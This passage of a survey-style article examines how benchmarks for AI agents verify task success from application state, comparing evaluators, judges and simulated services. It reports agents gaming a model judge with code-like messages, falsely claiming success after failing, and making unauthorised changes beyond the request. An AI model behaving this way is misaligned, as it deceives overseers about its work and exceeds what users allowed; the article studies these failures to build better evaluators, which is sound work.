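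The evaluator also assumes that each scenario has only one correct set of writes. The simulated phone has two messaging apps, Messages and Chats, and an agent that sends the right text to the right person through the wrong app fails. τ-bench is more tolerant because it accepts any sequence of calls that produces the expected database, though it also requires a single correct outcome. Gaia2 tries to justify the assumption with precise requests. One asks for the city where most of the user's friends live, defines a friend as someone the user has a one-to-one chat with, and says to pick the first city alphabetically if there is a tie. But Froger and colleagues acknowledge that such precision can make a request less realistic or give away the solution.

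When Meta used the evaluator to train an agent, the agent learned to fill its final message in search scenarios with strings that resembled program code. One task was to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. The agent said it had found the answer, then wrote long, convoluted conditional instructions for working it out, without naming anyone. The language model that did the soft check accepted the message. The designers then added another soft check of the general style of the agent's messages, whatever the task, and they report that this stopped the problem in later training.

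The evaluator had the right answer but compared it badly, so the agent could do this without seeing the expected answer or changing the evaluator's code. Andrews and colleagues conclude that evaluators need a greater advantage over agents, which could mean "better tools and/or more compute for the verifier". More information about the state would not have helped here, because the database shows only that the agent sent a message, not whether the message makes sense.

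### Checking the steps along the way

*ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), an Apple benchmark with 34 tools and 1,032 scenarios, evaluates an agent using both its calls and the changing state. It stores a snapshot of every database and the whole conversation for each turn. All tools can access this record, but the agent cannot manipulate it directly and sees only the messages it sends or receives.

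In one scenario, the user asks the agent to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The user doesn't mention this, and the agent finds out when `send_message` returns an error. The evaluator looks for four *milestones*, which are events that must happen during the run:

1. The settings database shows that cellular service is on.
2. The agent calls `search_contacts` with the right arguments, before or after the first milestone.
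3. The agent calls `send_message` with the right arguments, after the first two milestones.
4. The messaging database contains a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the right text.

The first and last milestones concern the state, and the other two concern calls. The evaluator scores how well each turn matches each milestone, from 0 to 1. It then assigns milestones to turns in whichever permitted order gives the highest average score. If the first three milestones match perfectly and the last scores 0.8, the run scores 0.95.

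Snapshots from every turn record changes that are missing from the final state. If the agent turns cellular service off again after sending the message, only an earlier snapshot shows that it was on. Partial scores can be misleading, because an agent that turns on the service and finds the contact but never sends the message would score about 0.5, although the user has gained nothing.

There are also *minefields*, which are events that must not happen. If a run matches any minefield, its total score is 0, whatever milestones it reached. Lu and colleagues use these mainly for tasks that are deliberately impossible. In one, the agent needs the current time but has no tool that provides it. It should never call `timestamp_diff`, which calculates the difference between two times, because it would have to invent one of them. GPT-4 called it with an invented time and scored 0. An unsolvable task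 can be fair if, as here, the evaluator rewards the agent for recognising that the task cannot be done.

The simulated user also gets some information that the agent lacks. In one scenario, the user wants to postpone a reminder. When the instructions contained only this goal, the simulated user invented the reminder's text if the agent asked about it. Lu and colleagues therefore give the simulated user the text, with an instruction not to reveal it. Across 1,032 conversations they reviewed, adding such notes reduced the share with invented information from 12.4% to 7.75%. Adding example conversations, which only the simulated user sees, reduced it further to 6.97%.

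Milestones take a lot of work to write. An intermediate milestone is fair only if every good solution passes through it, so the writer has to know every way to solve the task with the tools. For each scenario, one expert wrote the milestones and another tested them by playing the agent. This can reveal problems that replaying a gold solution would miss, since the tester has to work out what to do.

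Apple's successor benchmark, *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), moves away from required steps. It uses 511 tools to test agents that work with images. The evaluator compares snapshots from before and after the run to check whether the right records were created, changed or deleted. Identifiers must match exactly, but text can match partly. This comparison gives partial credit. The main score comes from a language model that reads the conversation, the tool calls and their results, and checks for side effects.

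Language models wrote the scenarios, so Ma and colleagues had to check that the scenarios could be solved. They gave a strong agent the expected changes, the criteria for success and a list of the tools it would need. A scenario passed if the agent scored at least 0.9 on the state comparison and the judge accepted the run. Human experts then reviewed the scenarios, because a solvable scenario may still not match the user's request. Of the 300 scenarios that reached this stage, the team corrected about 50 and removed 42, even though all had already passed an automatic quality filter. An agent that is given the answer can show that the tools are sufficient, but reviewers still have to judge whether the images and the conversation contain enough information to find that answer.

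### Testing the changes made by a program

AppWorld gives its agents more freedom in how they act. Princeton HAL's *AppWorld Normal*, a leaderboard page, describes a simulated world of about 100 people and nine everyday apps, which agents operate through 457 functions. *ProST* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test small language models, lists imitations of Gmail, Spotify and Venmo among the apps. The agent writes programs that call the functions. A typical solution to one of the 750 tasks has about 50 lines of code and makes around ten calls.

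The agent has so much freedom that a designer could hardly list every acceptable sequence of calls. AppWorld instead checks the final database against several hand-written assertions, all of which must hold. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026), an audit, describes them as unit tests over database changes. These tests can detect changes the user did not ask for. If a task is to pay one friend back, a test can require exactly one new payment and no changes in the other apps. The agent can still choose its own route, but a second payment to someone else would fail the test. How much a test catches depends on which changes its author allowed and which parts of the database it covers.

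Agents that write code are also harder to separate from the evaluator. If an agent can only request tools by name, the harness can refuse any name not on its list, but a program might try to import the evaluator's code or open its files. MM-ToolSandBox, which also lets agents write programs, has three layers of protection modelled on AppWorld's. It rejects programs with forbidden imports before running them, restricts access to files and system functions while they run, and limits their running time and output.

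The table compares the six designs. The τ²-bench row covers only the telecom tasks.

| Benchmark | What the agent may call | What the evaluator reads | When it reads | What it compares | How designers show solvability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 15 shop tools or 13 airline tools | Database and the agent's messages | After the run | Whole database with the result of the gold solution; required figures | Gold solution made of agent tools; repeated trial runs |
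| τ²-bench | 13 tools for company records; the customer operates the phone | Company and phone databases | After the run | Conditions set by assertion functions | Automatic check of a gold solution that uses only agent and user tools |
| Gaia2 | App tools with the agent label | Log of the agent's writes | Usually after each turn | Each write with an annotated one | Review by independent annotators; people can solve the tasks |
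| ToolSandbox | A selection from 34 tools | Snapshots from every turn and the agent's calls | After the run | Events that must or must not happen | A second expert plays the agent |
| MM-ToolSandBox | 511 tools, which the agent finds by searching | First and last snapshots; conversation and calls | After the run | Expected changes to records; a judge's criteria | An agent that knows the answer, then human review |
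| AppWorld | 457 functions, called from code | Database changes | After the run | Conditions set by hand-written tests | Reference solution that passes the tests |

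## Reading state from real applications, and what is done when it cannot be read

The designers who build a simulated shop also build its database, so they know where every record is. A benchmark that uses real software, such as a word processor or a phone's calendar, has to work with data formats that someone else designed. The evidence of what the agent did may be in a file, a database or the program's memory. If the software runs on another company's servers, the evaluator may have no access to the state.

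### Pages, files and databases

WebArena is one of three benchmarks from 2023 and 2024 that established the main ways of reading real applications. It has 812 tasks on websites that the benchmark hosts itself, including a shop, a forum and GitLab, a site for managing code. For tasks that change a site, a short program finds the relevant content by querying a database, calling the site's API (its interface for other programs) or selecting an element on a page. In one task, the agent has to ask on the forum whether people need a car in New York. The evaluator finds the newest post and checks that its address is in the New York section and its text contains "a car in NYC". This check would not detect a stray comment elsewhere on the forum. A corrected version of the benchmark, WebArena-Verified, has since appeared.

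AndroidWorld has 116 tasks across 20 phone apps. The agent sees the screen and taps or types. The evaluator connects through Android's developer tools, which let it read files, settings and the apps' databases. To check whether the agent created a calendar event, the evaluator looks for a matching row in the calendar app's database. The harness uses the same access to fill the apps with starting records and clean up afterwards.

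OSWorld gives the agent a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with a browser, office programs and an image editor. After the run, one function fetches the evidence, for example by copying a file out of the machine or reading the address in the active browser tab. A second function compares the evidence with the expected result. The first version needed 134 evaluation functions for its 369 tasks, because a spreadsheet, a browser setting and an edited photo each need their own reader and their own test of correctness.

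XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that the team spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release, then received about 300 reports of problems over the next 15 months. About ten people worked on the repairs for two months. Where possible, they changed the evaluator and left the task alone so that scores would stay roughly comparable. In one task, the agent must set double line spacing for the first two paragraphs of a document. The empty line between them also changes if the agent selects both paragraphs together, but not if it selects them one at a time. The user would accept either document, but an evaluator that expects one exact file fails one of them.

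Some checks are still too loose or too strict. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed a later version of OSWorld, describes a task in which the user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The evaluator checks only that the zoom level has fallen from 260%, so a zoom level of 10%, which is unreadable, also passes. In another task, the user wants to see rental cars for certain dates, and the evaluator also requires pickup and return at noon, which the user never mentioned.

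### An edit that has not reached the disk

Suppose an agent sets the line spacing correctly but stops without saving. The screen shows the new spacing, but the file on disk still has the old spacing because the word processor holds the change only in memory. An evaluator that checks a copy of the file will mark the run as failed.

Whether the agent deserves this depends on the instruction and on what happened before the read.

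| Instruction | What the agent did | What the evaluator finds | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the spacing and save the file | Changed it, didn't save | Old file | Agent |
| Change the spacing | Changed it, didn't save | Old file | Benchmark, which requires a step the user didn't ask for |
| Change the spacing and save the file | Changed it and saved, but the program is still writing | Old or incomplete file | Benchmark, which read too early |

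The second row is debatable. A colleague who edited a document for someone would normally save it, but a user sitting at the computer might prefer to review the change before saving it.

For many such cases, OSWorld's task configuration includes a step that saves the file after the agent has stopped. The harness brings the document's window to the front, presses Ctrl+S, waits briefly and then fetches the file. This removes the false fail in the second row, but the evaluator now changes the state before reading it. If the agent had saved a correct version and then made a stray edit, the keystroke would overwrite the good file with the bad one. If a dialog box is open, the keystroke may not save anything. The benchmark also stops measuring whether agents remember to save.

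The alternative is to make saving part of the task. For OSWorld-Verified, XLANG Lab added exact file names, locations and formats to some instructions. An agent that leaves the result unsaved in memory has then not followed its instructions.

Slow writes need a different solution, because the agent has already finished its work. A fixed delay works only if it is long enough for the slowest machine, and XLANG Lab had to adjust its delays repeatedly for different types of cloud computer. Reading the file repeatedly until it stops changing, up to a time limit, would be more reliable.

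Timing can also spoil a run before the agent starts. In one OSWorld task, the user asks the agent to insert a screenshot at the cursor. The harness opens the document and presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor is still loading, the keystrokes are lost, and an agent that follows the instruction puts the screenshot in the wrong place. XLANG Lab fixed this kind of fault by making the function that opens a file wait until the file is open.

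### Websites outside the benchmark's control

About 10% of OSWorld's tasks depend on live websites, according to Epoch AI. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor, and the evaluator looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code. A redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass, however well the agent did. XLANG Lab lists sites that blocked the agent as a robot, sites that changed their addresses, and a speed-test site that removed the export button one task relied on. Another eight tasks use Google Drive. XLANG Lab warns on the benchmark's website that these may fail during set-up because of network changes, and it allows testers to leave them out. Epoch AI says most testers do.

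On a live site, the evaluator can't query the company's database, so it has to rely mostly on the agent's browser. OSWorld-Verified therefore changed some checks to use the page's URL instead of its structure, and allowed approximate matches. URLs often contain the search filters, such as dates and a destination, and may stay the same when the page layout changes. But a URL shows only what the agent requested, which may be enough to check a search. To check a booking, the evaluator would need the record the site stored.

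*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor from XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaces live services with 31 self-hosted websites, including imitations of email, banking and team chat. The evaluator can read the final state of these sites, and the harness can start every run from the same records or send the agent a new email halfway through. The drawback is that agents do not face obstacles found on the real web, such as changing layouts and bot checks.

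The tasks are also much longer, with a median of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person, so a single pass-or-fail verdict would hide how much of a task the agent completed. The evaluator checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order. In the paper's tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks but earned 54.8% of the available credit. Language models judge what code can't easily check, such as whether an email suits the occasion. Their answers to yes-or-no checklists account for 11.53% of the total score. The designers tested each judging prompt on correct results and on wrong results that resemble them.

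Even with more access to the state, the designers still had to choose what to check. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the evaluator checks only the stops along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route. The designers looked for such loopholes, and for checks that would fail acceptable work, by having two people complete every task and by reading the runs of several strong agents.

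### Copies of business software

Companies do much of their work in online services such as Slack, a messaging program, whose databases a benchmark can't read. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built copies of four of these services for *Agent-Diff*: Slack, Box (file storage), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. The agent writes commands that send requests to the services' real web addresses, and the harness redirects these requests to the copies. Each copy stores its state in an ordinary database. Every run gets its own database with the same starting records.

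The evaluator copies all the tables immediately before and after the run and computes the difference, ΔS, which consists of every record that the agent added, deleted or changed. It then tests ΔS in two ways:

1. *Required changes.* Each assertion names a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and the number of records that should match.
2. *Unexplained changes.* Every change in ΔS must either match an assertion or involve only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update.

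A run passes if all assertions hold and nothing remains unexplained. In one task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the one in the wrong folder and add the tag "Latin_America" to the other. A run that also renamed a folder would produce these changes:

| Change in the database | Explained by |
|---|---|
| The misfiled copy is gone | First assertion |
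| The other copy has the new tag | Second assertion |
| The other copy has a new update time | Ignore list |
| A folder has a new name | Nothing, so the score is 0 |

The rule also overrides partial credit, so an agent that satisfies eight of ten assertions but deletes an unrelated record gets 0 out of 10. ToolSandbox's minefields, by contrast, require their author to name each forbidden event in advance.

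τ-bench compares whole databases, so it does catch unrelated changes, although Pysklo and colleagues say it doesn't. Agent-Diff adds tolerance for harmless differences, since an assertion can accept any text that contains a certain phrase, and an ignore list excludes differences that don't matter. But the task author has to foresee every harmless change a good agent might cause, because a change covered by neither the assertions nor the ignore list wrongly fails the agent. Pysklo and colleagues reviewed the assertions and the ignore list by hand for each of the 224 tasks.

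In 147 tasks, the request leaves out identifiers that the agent must look up, such as the internal number of a file. Reviewers confirmed that the service's own functions reveal these identifiers and that the agent has permission to use them.

### Testing the copy against the original

A verdict based on a copy of a service is only as reliable as the copy. Pysklo and colleagues define an ideal copy `f̂` of a real service `f` as one where `f(r, S) = f̂(r, S)` for any request `r` and state `S` that the tasks involve. The result includes both the reply and the new state. They tested for less than this, sending identical requests to the real services and the copies and comparing only the structure of the replies, such as field names, data types and error codes. A copy could therefore pass while storing different data from the real service.

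The copies also omit effects that might matter to a user, such as notifications. Pysklo and colleagues consider these irrelevant because the agent can't see them. But if an agent creates a meeting and deletes it a moment later, the real service may already have sent invitations to a dozen people, while the two snapshots would show no difference.

Li, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSBENCH*, give the fullest account of such testing. ClawsBench has 44 tasks on imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. Its designers avoided the real services partly because an agent can do irreversible damage there, for example by forwarding confidential files. They tested each imitation in four steps:

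1. Send requests to the real service from a real account and store the replies. There are 169 of these recorded pairs.
2. Compare the imitation's replies with them at every level, including which fields are present, what type of value each holds and how a request changes the records.
3. Turn the comparisons into automatic tests, 328 in all.
4. Keep a list of which functions of the real service the imitation covers.

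The comparisons revealed 11 recurring kinds of bug. In the most common, the imitation returned the complete record after a change, while the real service returned only a few fields. An agent could therefore confirm its work from the imitation's reply alone, whereas with the real service it would have to look the record up. In another kind, a request changed the imitation's records differently from the real service's. An evaluator would then read the imitation's records correctly but misjudge what the agent would have done to a real account.

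Li and colleagues fixed all 11 kinds before running the benchmark and documented two remaining differences. For example, the imitation Google Calendar always includes certain details about an event's creator that the real service sometimes leaves out, but no evaluator uses those details.

The imitations cover 189 of the 248 functions that the real services offer. The Google Calendar imitation is complete, but the Slack one covers only 45 of 83 functions. An agent that tries a sensible method outside this range gets an error that it would not get from the real service. The recordings date from March 2026, within two weeks of the experiments, and the tests can't show that the services still behave the same way.

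### Inferring the state from tool calls

Building copies of real applications takes a lot of work. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, cite AppWorld, whose developers wrote about 100,000 lines of code over 14 months. The benchmark that Chuang and colleagues built at PayPal has no database, and language models simulate every part of the environment.

Each of the 208 test cases, or scenarios, is a written specification. It gives the user's goal, facts about the user, the starting state, the expected final state and the expected behaviour of the agent. Suppose a user with a balance of $450 wants to add $100. A run would go as follows:

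1. A model playing the user makes the request.
2. The agent calls a tool in plain language, asking it to add $100 to the balance.
3. A model playing the tool reads the starting facts and the current inferred state, then writes a reply, such as a confirmation.
4. A *state tracker*, also a language model, reads everything so far and writes down the new state. It changes the balance to $550 only if the tool's reply indicates success.
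5. After the conversation, a judge model compares this *proxy state* and the transcript with the specification. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was to blame.

The tracker works out the state from the full history each time instead of updating its previous answer, so that one mistake doesn't automatically carry over to every later state. People checked 50 of its answers and found 92% correct.

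Chuang and colleagues state that people and the judge agree in more than 90% of cases. In their detailed results, two experts labelled 50 conversations. Both experts and the judge agreed on whether the tools had invented information in 94.7% of cases, and on whether the user had in another 94.7%. They agreed on the most important verdict, whether the agent had reached the goal, in 82.7%. The three figures average 90.7%. This measure is strict because any disagreement between the experts counts against it, so the judge may agree with a single expert on the main verdict more than 82.7% of the time. Still, the evidence for that verdict is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

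The scores also depend on which models run the benchmark. The table gives the percentage of goals that each agent completed in three set-ups.

| Agent | Default models | GPT-5 simulates, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges | Gemini 2.5 Pro does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 85.8 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-30B after extra training | 77.3 | 71.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.7 | 62.2 | 68.6 |
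| Qwen3-30B | 65.6 | 53.8 | 64.6 |

The agents rank in the same order in every column, so the method seems useful for ranking them. But the second column is 5 to 12 points below the first, which makes it hard to say how often any agent actually succeeds. The second row supports the method, because the extra training used runs that the default judge had approved, and the improvement also appears when a different model judges.

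The tracker's only sources of information are the specification and the transcript. This weakness causes less trouble in this simulation than it might seem, because there is no hidden database that could contradict the tools. If the simulated tool confirms a payment, the payment has happened. The method therefore can't test whether an agent notices a wrong confirmation from a tool, unless someone writes one into the scenario.

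Chuang and colleagues propose the method to save engineering work, not to evaluate agents on closed services. On a closed service, it would run into the problem of identical transcripts, because the tracker can't add a fact that the service's replies leave out.

### Inspecting the live workspace

A model can also look for the evidence itself. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes a system for training agents that operate desktop programs and websites. Many of its tasks have no dedicated checking program, because writing one for every document format and application would take too long. After the agent stops, the harness keeps the virtual machine or browser running, and a second agent acts as evaluator.

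This evaluator has tools that the tested agent lacks. It can retrieve any step, screenshot or file from the record of the run. It can also run read-only commands on the live machine, take new screenshots, and operate the programs or the agent's own browser session. For each requirement, it chooses what to look at and keeps looking if the first observation doesn't settle whether the requirement was met.

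In the report's example, the agent had to export a spreadsheet as a PDF. The record shows that the agent gave the export command, but the export may have failed. Even if a file check finds a PDF, it may be empty or contain the wrong sheet. The evaluator has to open the PDF and compare it with the spreadsheet to tell whether the contents are right. The same approach would help with the unsaved document, since the evaluator could see both the correct text in the window and the old file on the disk, and decide which one the user had asked for.

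However, inspecting a live program can change it. For example, opening an unread email usually marks it as read. If the task was to leave the other messages untouched, the agent might fail a later check because of something the evaluator did. NorthCUA's harness therefore preserves evidence of the final state from before the inspection and logs the evaluator's operations separately from the agent's, so a reviewer can tell which of them opened the email. In its report, the evaluator must link each judgement to the evidence for it and state how certain the judgement is, and it can leave a question unresolved. The same precaution would make OSWorld's automatic Ctrl+S easier to audit, because a copy of the file from before the keystroke would show what the agent itself had saved.

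This evaluator is less repeatable than a fixed program that reads a database. It may inspect different things in two identical runs, and it can miss a change if it doesn't look in the right place. On a website that someone else runs, it can still read only what the site displays. Claw-Eval's test with server logs showed that more evidence doesn't guarantee a better judgement. The NorthCUA team uses the evaluator mainly to select good runs as training examples and to study failures. The team relies on tasks with executable checks for the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, where an agent would have the most opportunity to exploit a judge's mistakes.

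## Experiments that change what the evaluator sees or who holds the tools

Researchers can test what an evaluator gains from reading the state by scoring the same runs with several evaluators, so that any difference in the verdicts comes from the evaluators. They can test the effect of tool access by keeping the tasks and the evaluator fixed and changing who can call which functions.

### What agents claim and what the records contain

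The easiest evidence of success to collect is the agent's own statement that it has finished. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared such statements with the recorded outcomes of 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models, taken from the benchmark's public leaderboard. Of the 1,730 runs that failed the benchmark's checks, 616 (36%) ended with a claim of success, such as a message that a refund had gone through. In another 753, the agent admitted a problem, asked a question or handed the customer to a person. The rest were unclear. By model, the share of failed runs that ended with a claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

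Advani sorted the messages with a list of typical phrases, and a manual check of 200 runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels. But this method uses only the closing message and the score. If an agent cancels a booking when it should have refused, and truthfully reports the cancellation, the run can count as a false claim. The count also depends on the benchmark's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on a system for generating evaluators, reports that τ²-bench's evaluator accepts at least one slightly wrong result on 33 tasks.

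AppWorld allows a cleaner comparison because its agents record their own verdict, success or failure, in a database field. Advani used only the two types of agent program that sometimes recorded failure, since the other two always recorded success. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, the agent had recorded success. These runs came from older models, such as GPT-4o.

Agents' claims of success are more reliable in some settings than in others. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write programs that control a robot. The three configurations claimed success after 88% to 98% of their successful attempts and after 15% to 34% of their failed ones. The browser tasks in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) are harder because the designers interfere with the website. Four of the six text-based agents ended nearly all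 of these runs by declaring the task complete, and 54% to 85% of the runs they declared complete had failed. In one failed run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order's status.

An agent can also succeed without reporting it. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical spaces, the model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs but never reported completion in 201 of them. An evaluator that relied on the agent's reports would count about half of these successful runs as failures.

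State checks have the opposite weakness, since they can ignore what the agent said. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs of a task to deliver audio clips in which a tool rejected the agent's first attempt. One agent acknowledged the failure, while the other said it had delivered the clips. Both later got permission, delivered the clips properly and received the full reward, because the evaluator checked only the delivery. Training on rewards that ignore honesty gives an agent no reason to be honest. Rewarding the appearance of success may be worse. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

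### The same runs under several evaluators

A model judge that reads the whole transcript has more to go on than the agent's last message. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested how much this helps. Im recorded 2,160 runs on τ²-bench's airline and shop tasks and scored each run with four evaluators:

- the benchmark's own comparison with the expected result
- a model judge that read the transcript
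- the same judge with the company's policy document
- a simple rule, which fails a run if the agent changed the database when the task called for no change, or changed nothing when the task called for a change

When the judge scored the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's comparison on only 56.2% of runs, and a coin toss would agree on about half. A very consistent judge can still be a poor substitute for a state check.

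Two people also labelled 120 of the runs independently of the evaluators. In 11 of these, the agent had made a change that the policy did not allow, such as cancelling a reservation the customer had no right to cancel. The evaluators judged these 11 runs as follows.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes it passed |
|---|---|
| Judge, with or without the policy or the full transcript | 10 or 11 |
| Judge using a stronger model | 6 |
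| The stronger judge with the policy | 0, but it also failed most of the correct runs |
| Simple rule | 0 |

The simple rule does well here because it uses the benchmark's answer key, which records whether each task calls for a change. A company monitoring real conversations has no such key. The rule would also pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation when the task called for cancelling a different one. Across all 120 labelled runs, Im found no significant difference in how well the rule and the stronger judge agreed with the human labels. The experiment doesn't isolate the value of reading the state, because the evaluators that did well also knew something about the expected result.

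Im also tested safeguards that reviewed the evidence before the agent changed anything, but they did not significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes. In the runs that Im traced, the safeguards blocked legitimate requests because the summary they read left out the order's status and the customer's proof of identity.

Advani varied a judge's evidence in more detail, using about 300 τ²-bench runs and five judge models. The study measured AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim of success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.576 with the full transcript, 0.632 when it also had the task's full specification, and 0.640 when Advani instead removed the agent's closing message. Judges tended to accept confident wording as evidence of completion, so removing the message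 helped about as much as adding the specification.

The transcripts did contain useful evidence. Advani trained a simple statistical classifier on the wording of closing messages, and it scored about 0.83 on unseen tasks. Reviewing the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. So runs with different outcomes often leave different transcripts, and the argument from identical transcripts applies only to some runs. However, the classifier's training labels came from the benchmark's checks, so training it still required access to the state. Its score also fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on shop runs, or the reverse. Half of the runs it flagged at the 10% level were false alarms.

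In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 516 labelled runs of 155 tasks to compare judges that only read the record of a run with judges that could also use tools. For tasks with files, databases and office programs, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final environment for the judge to inspect. For web-search tasks, the judge could look up facts. Tools raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.13, to 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false passes and false fails.

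This is fairly direct evidence that inspection helps and that a judge with tools still makes many mistakes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of state alone, because 61 of the tasks are web searches and a judge with tools takes more steps, which gives it more opportunity to reason. Shi and colleagues also left out tasks whose final state they could not reproduce reliably, which are the ones where inspection would be hardest.

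### Strict rules and lenient judges

An evaluator can have all the evidence it needs and still judge it by the wrong standard. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), six experts reviewed 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks. They saw the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots were not enough. The paper compares their labels with those from the benchmarks' own rules and from 12 model judges.

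*ARE* reports a similar test of Gaia2's evaluator on 450 runs that people had labelled. The test compared the evaluator with a plain judge, a language model that received all of the agent's actions and all of the criteria in one prompt. The table shows the results of both tests. Precision is the share of passed runs that deserved to pass, and recall is the share of deserving runs that passed.

| Test | Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
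|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | The benchmarks' own rules | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| AgentRewardBench | Most precise model judge (GPT-4o) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Gaia2 | Structured evaluator | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Gaia2 | Plain model judge | 0.53 | 0.83 |

On the web tasks, the rules rejected 44% of the runs that experts considered successful. In one WebArena task, the agent has to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. One agent answered with a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, and it failed because the rule accepted only the park's name.

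Such errors can also change which model looks better. On WebArena, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than GPT-4o when the rules judged success (29.5% to 25.6%), but lower when the experts did (33.3% to 42.3%). These results are from early 2025 and apply to the original WebArena, not the corrected version.

The judges were too lenient instead. In one run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and passed the run. Showing a judge more of the page didn't reliably help. A judge based on GPT-4o mini had a precision of 61% with neither a screenshot nor a text description of the final page, 65% with the screenshot, and 62% with both. About 93% of its warnings about unintended side effects were wrong, which made it almost useless for finding them.

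For Gaia2, the structured evaluator agreed with the human labels on 98% of runs and the plain judge on 72%. Nearly half of the runs that the plain judge passed should have failed. Both evaluators used Llama 3.3 70B and were given the agent's actions, so the comparison tests structured checking, not access to the state. The structured evaluator uses the model only for small questions and ordinary code for the rest, while the plain judge uses the model to check everything at once.

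The 98% figure also measures something narrower than the experts' labels on the web tasks. People labelled each Gaia2 run with the verdict the evaluator should give under the benchmark's rules. If the evaluator fails a run because the agent used the wrong messaging app, that verdict therefore counts as correct, even if the user would not have minded. The test shows that the evaluator applies the rules accurately, but it does not measure whether the rules are fair.

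### Unauthorised changes in successful runs

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents that complete a task also change something they shouldn't. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and each of 11 models attempted every task once. A program replays the agent's changes on a copy of the starting records, then separately checks whether the requested result is there and whether the task's list of permitted changes covers everything the agent changed.

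Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% also included an unauthorised change, but about three quarters of those runs were on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but there are two such emails. The agent is supposed to ask which one, and any change it makes before asking counts as a violation. The ambiguous tasks have no goal to check, so every run on them counts as reaching the goal. On the other 156 tasks, the rate was 4.1%.

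An evaluator that checks only whether the agent reached the goal can miss large differences between models. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both reached the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

The agents received all the starting records in their prompt, so hidden state can't explain these violations. But they did not receive the list of permitted changes, and some of its entries are debatable. For example, if a user asks to move a meeting with external partners, sending those partners an updated invitation counts as a violation, though many users would expect it. The result also applies mainly to evaluators that check only part of the final state, since comparing the whole database would catch most of the extra changes.

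Some violations leave no extra change. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check, in 27% to 78% of passing τ-bench runs. Their definition of misconduct is much wider than SABENCH's, and language models made some of the judgements.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to check for one such problem. Its evaluator records what the agent had learned before each action. Suppose a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge. The agent looks up a different charge with the same amount, then refunds the right one. The final state is correct, but the run fails because the agent had no evidence that the charge was a duplicate. Across 656 cases, the best combination of model and agent program, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, succeeded in 67.2%. It succeeded in 97.7% when it only had to decide whether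 a proposed action should go ahead. The overall score counts unsupported actions together with ordinary failures, so it doesn't give the share of correct results that a state check would have wrongly accepted.

This evaluator uses its wider access to reconstruct the agent's narrower view, which helps it avoid crediting the agent for a lucky guess. But it can also be unfair in a new way, because the agent never sees the list of facts it has to establish.

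### Evaluators written by language models

State checks are expensive to write by hand. MCPMark, a benchmark with tasks on files, databases and online services, needed several hours of expert work for each task and its evaluator. VeriEvolve, by Li and colleagues, has language models write the evaluators instead, using a read-only view of the state. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model reads the instruction and the starting state, then describes several possible final states. Some are correct, some are wrong, and some are nearly right.
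2. Ordinary code creates these example states in copies of the environment.
3. A model writes a program that judges the examples through the read-only view, and revises it until it accepts at least 90% of the correct ones and rejects at least 80% of the near misses.
4. The program is then fixed and serves to score agents.

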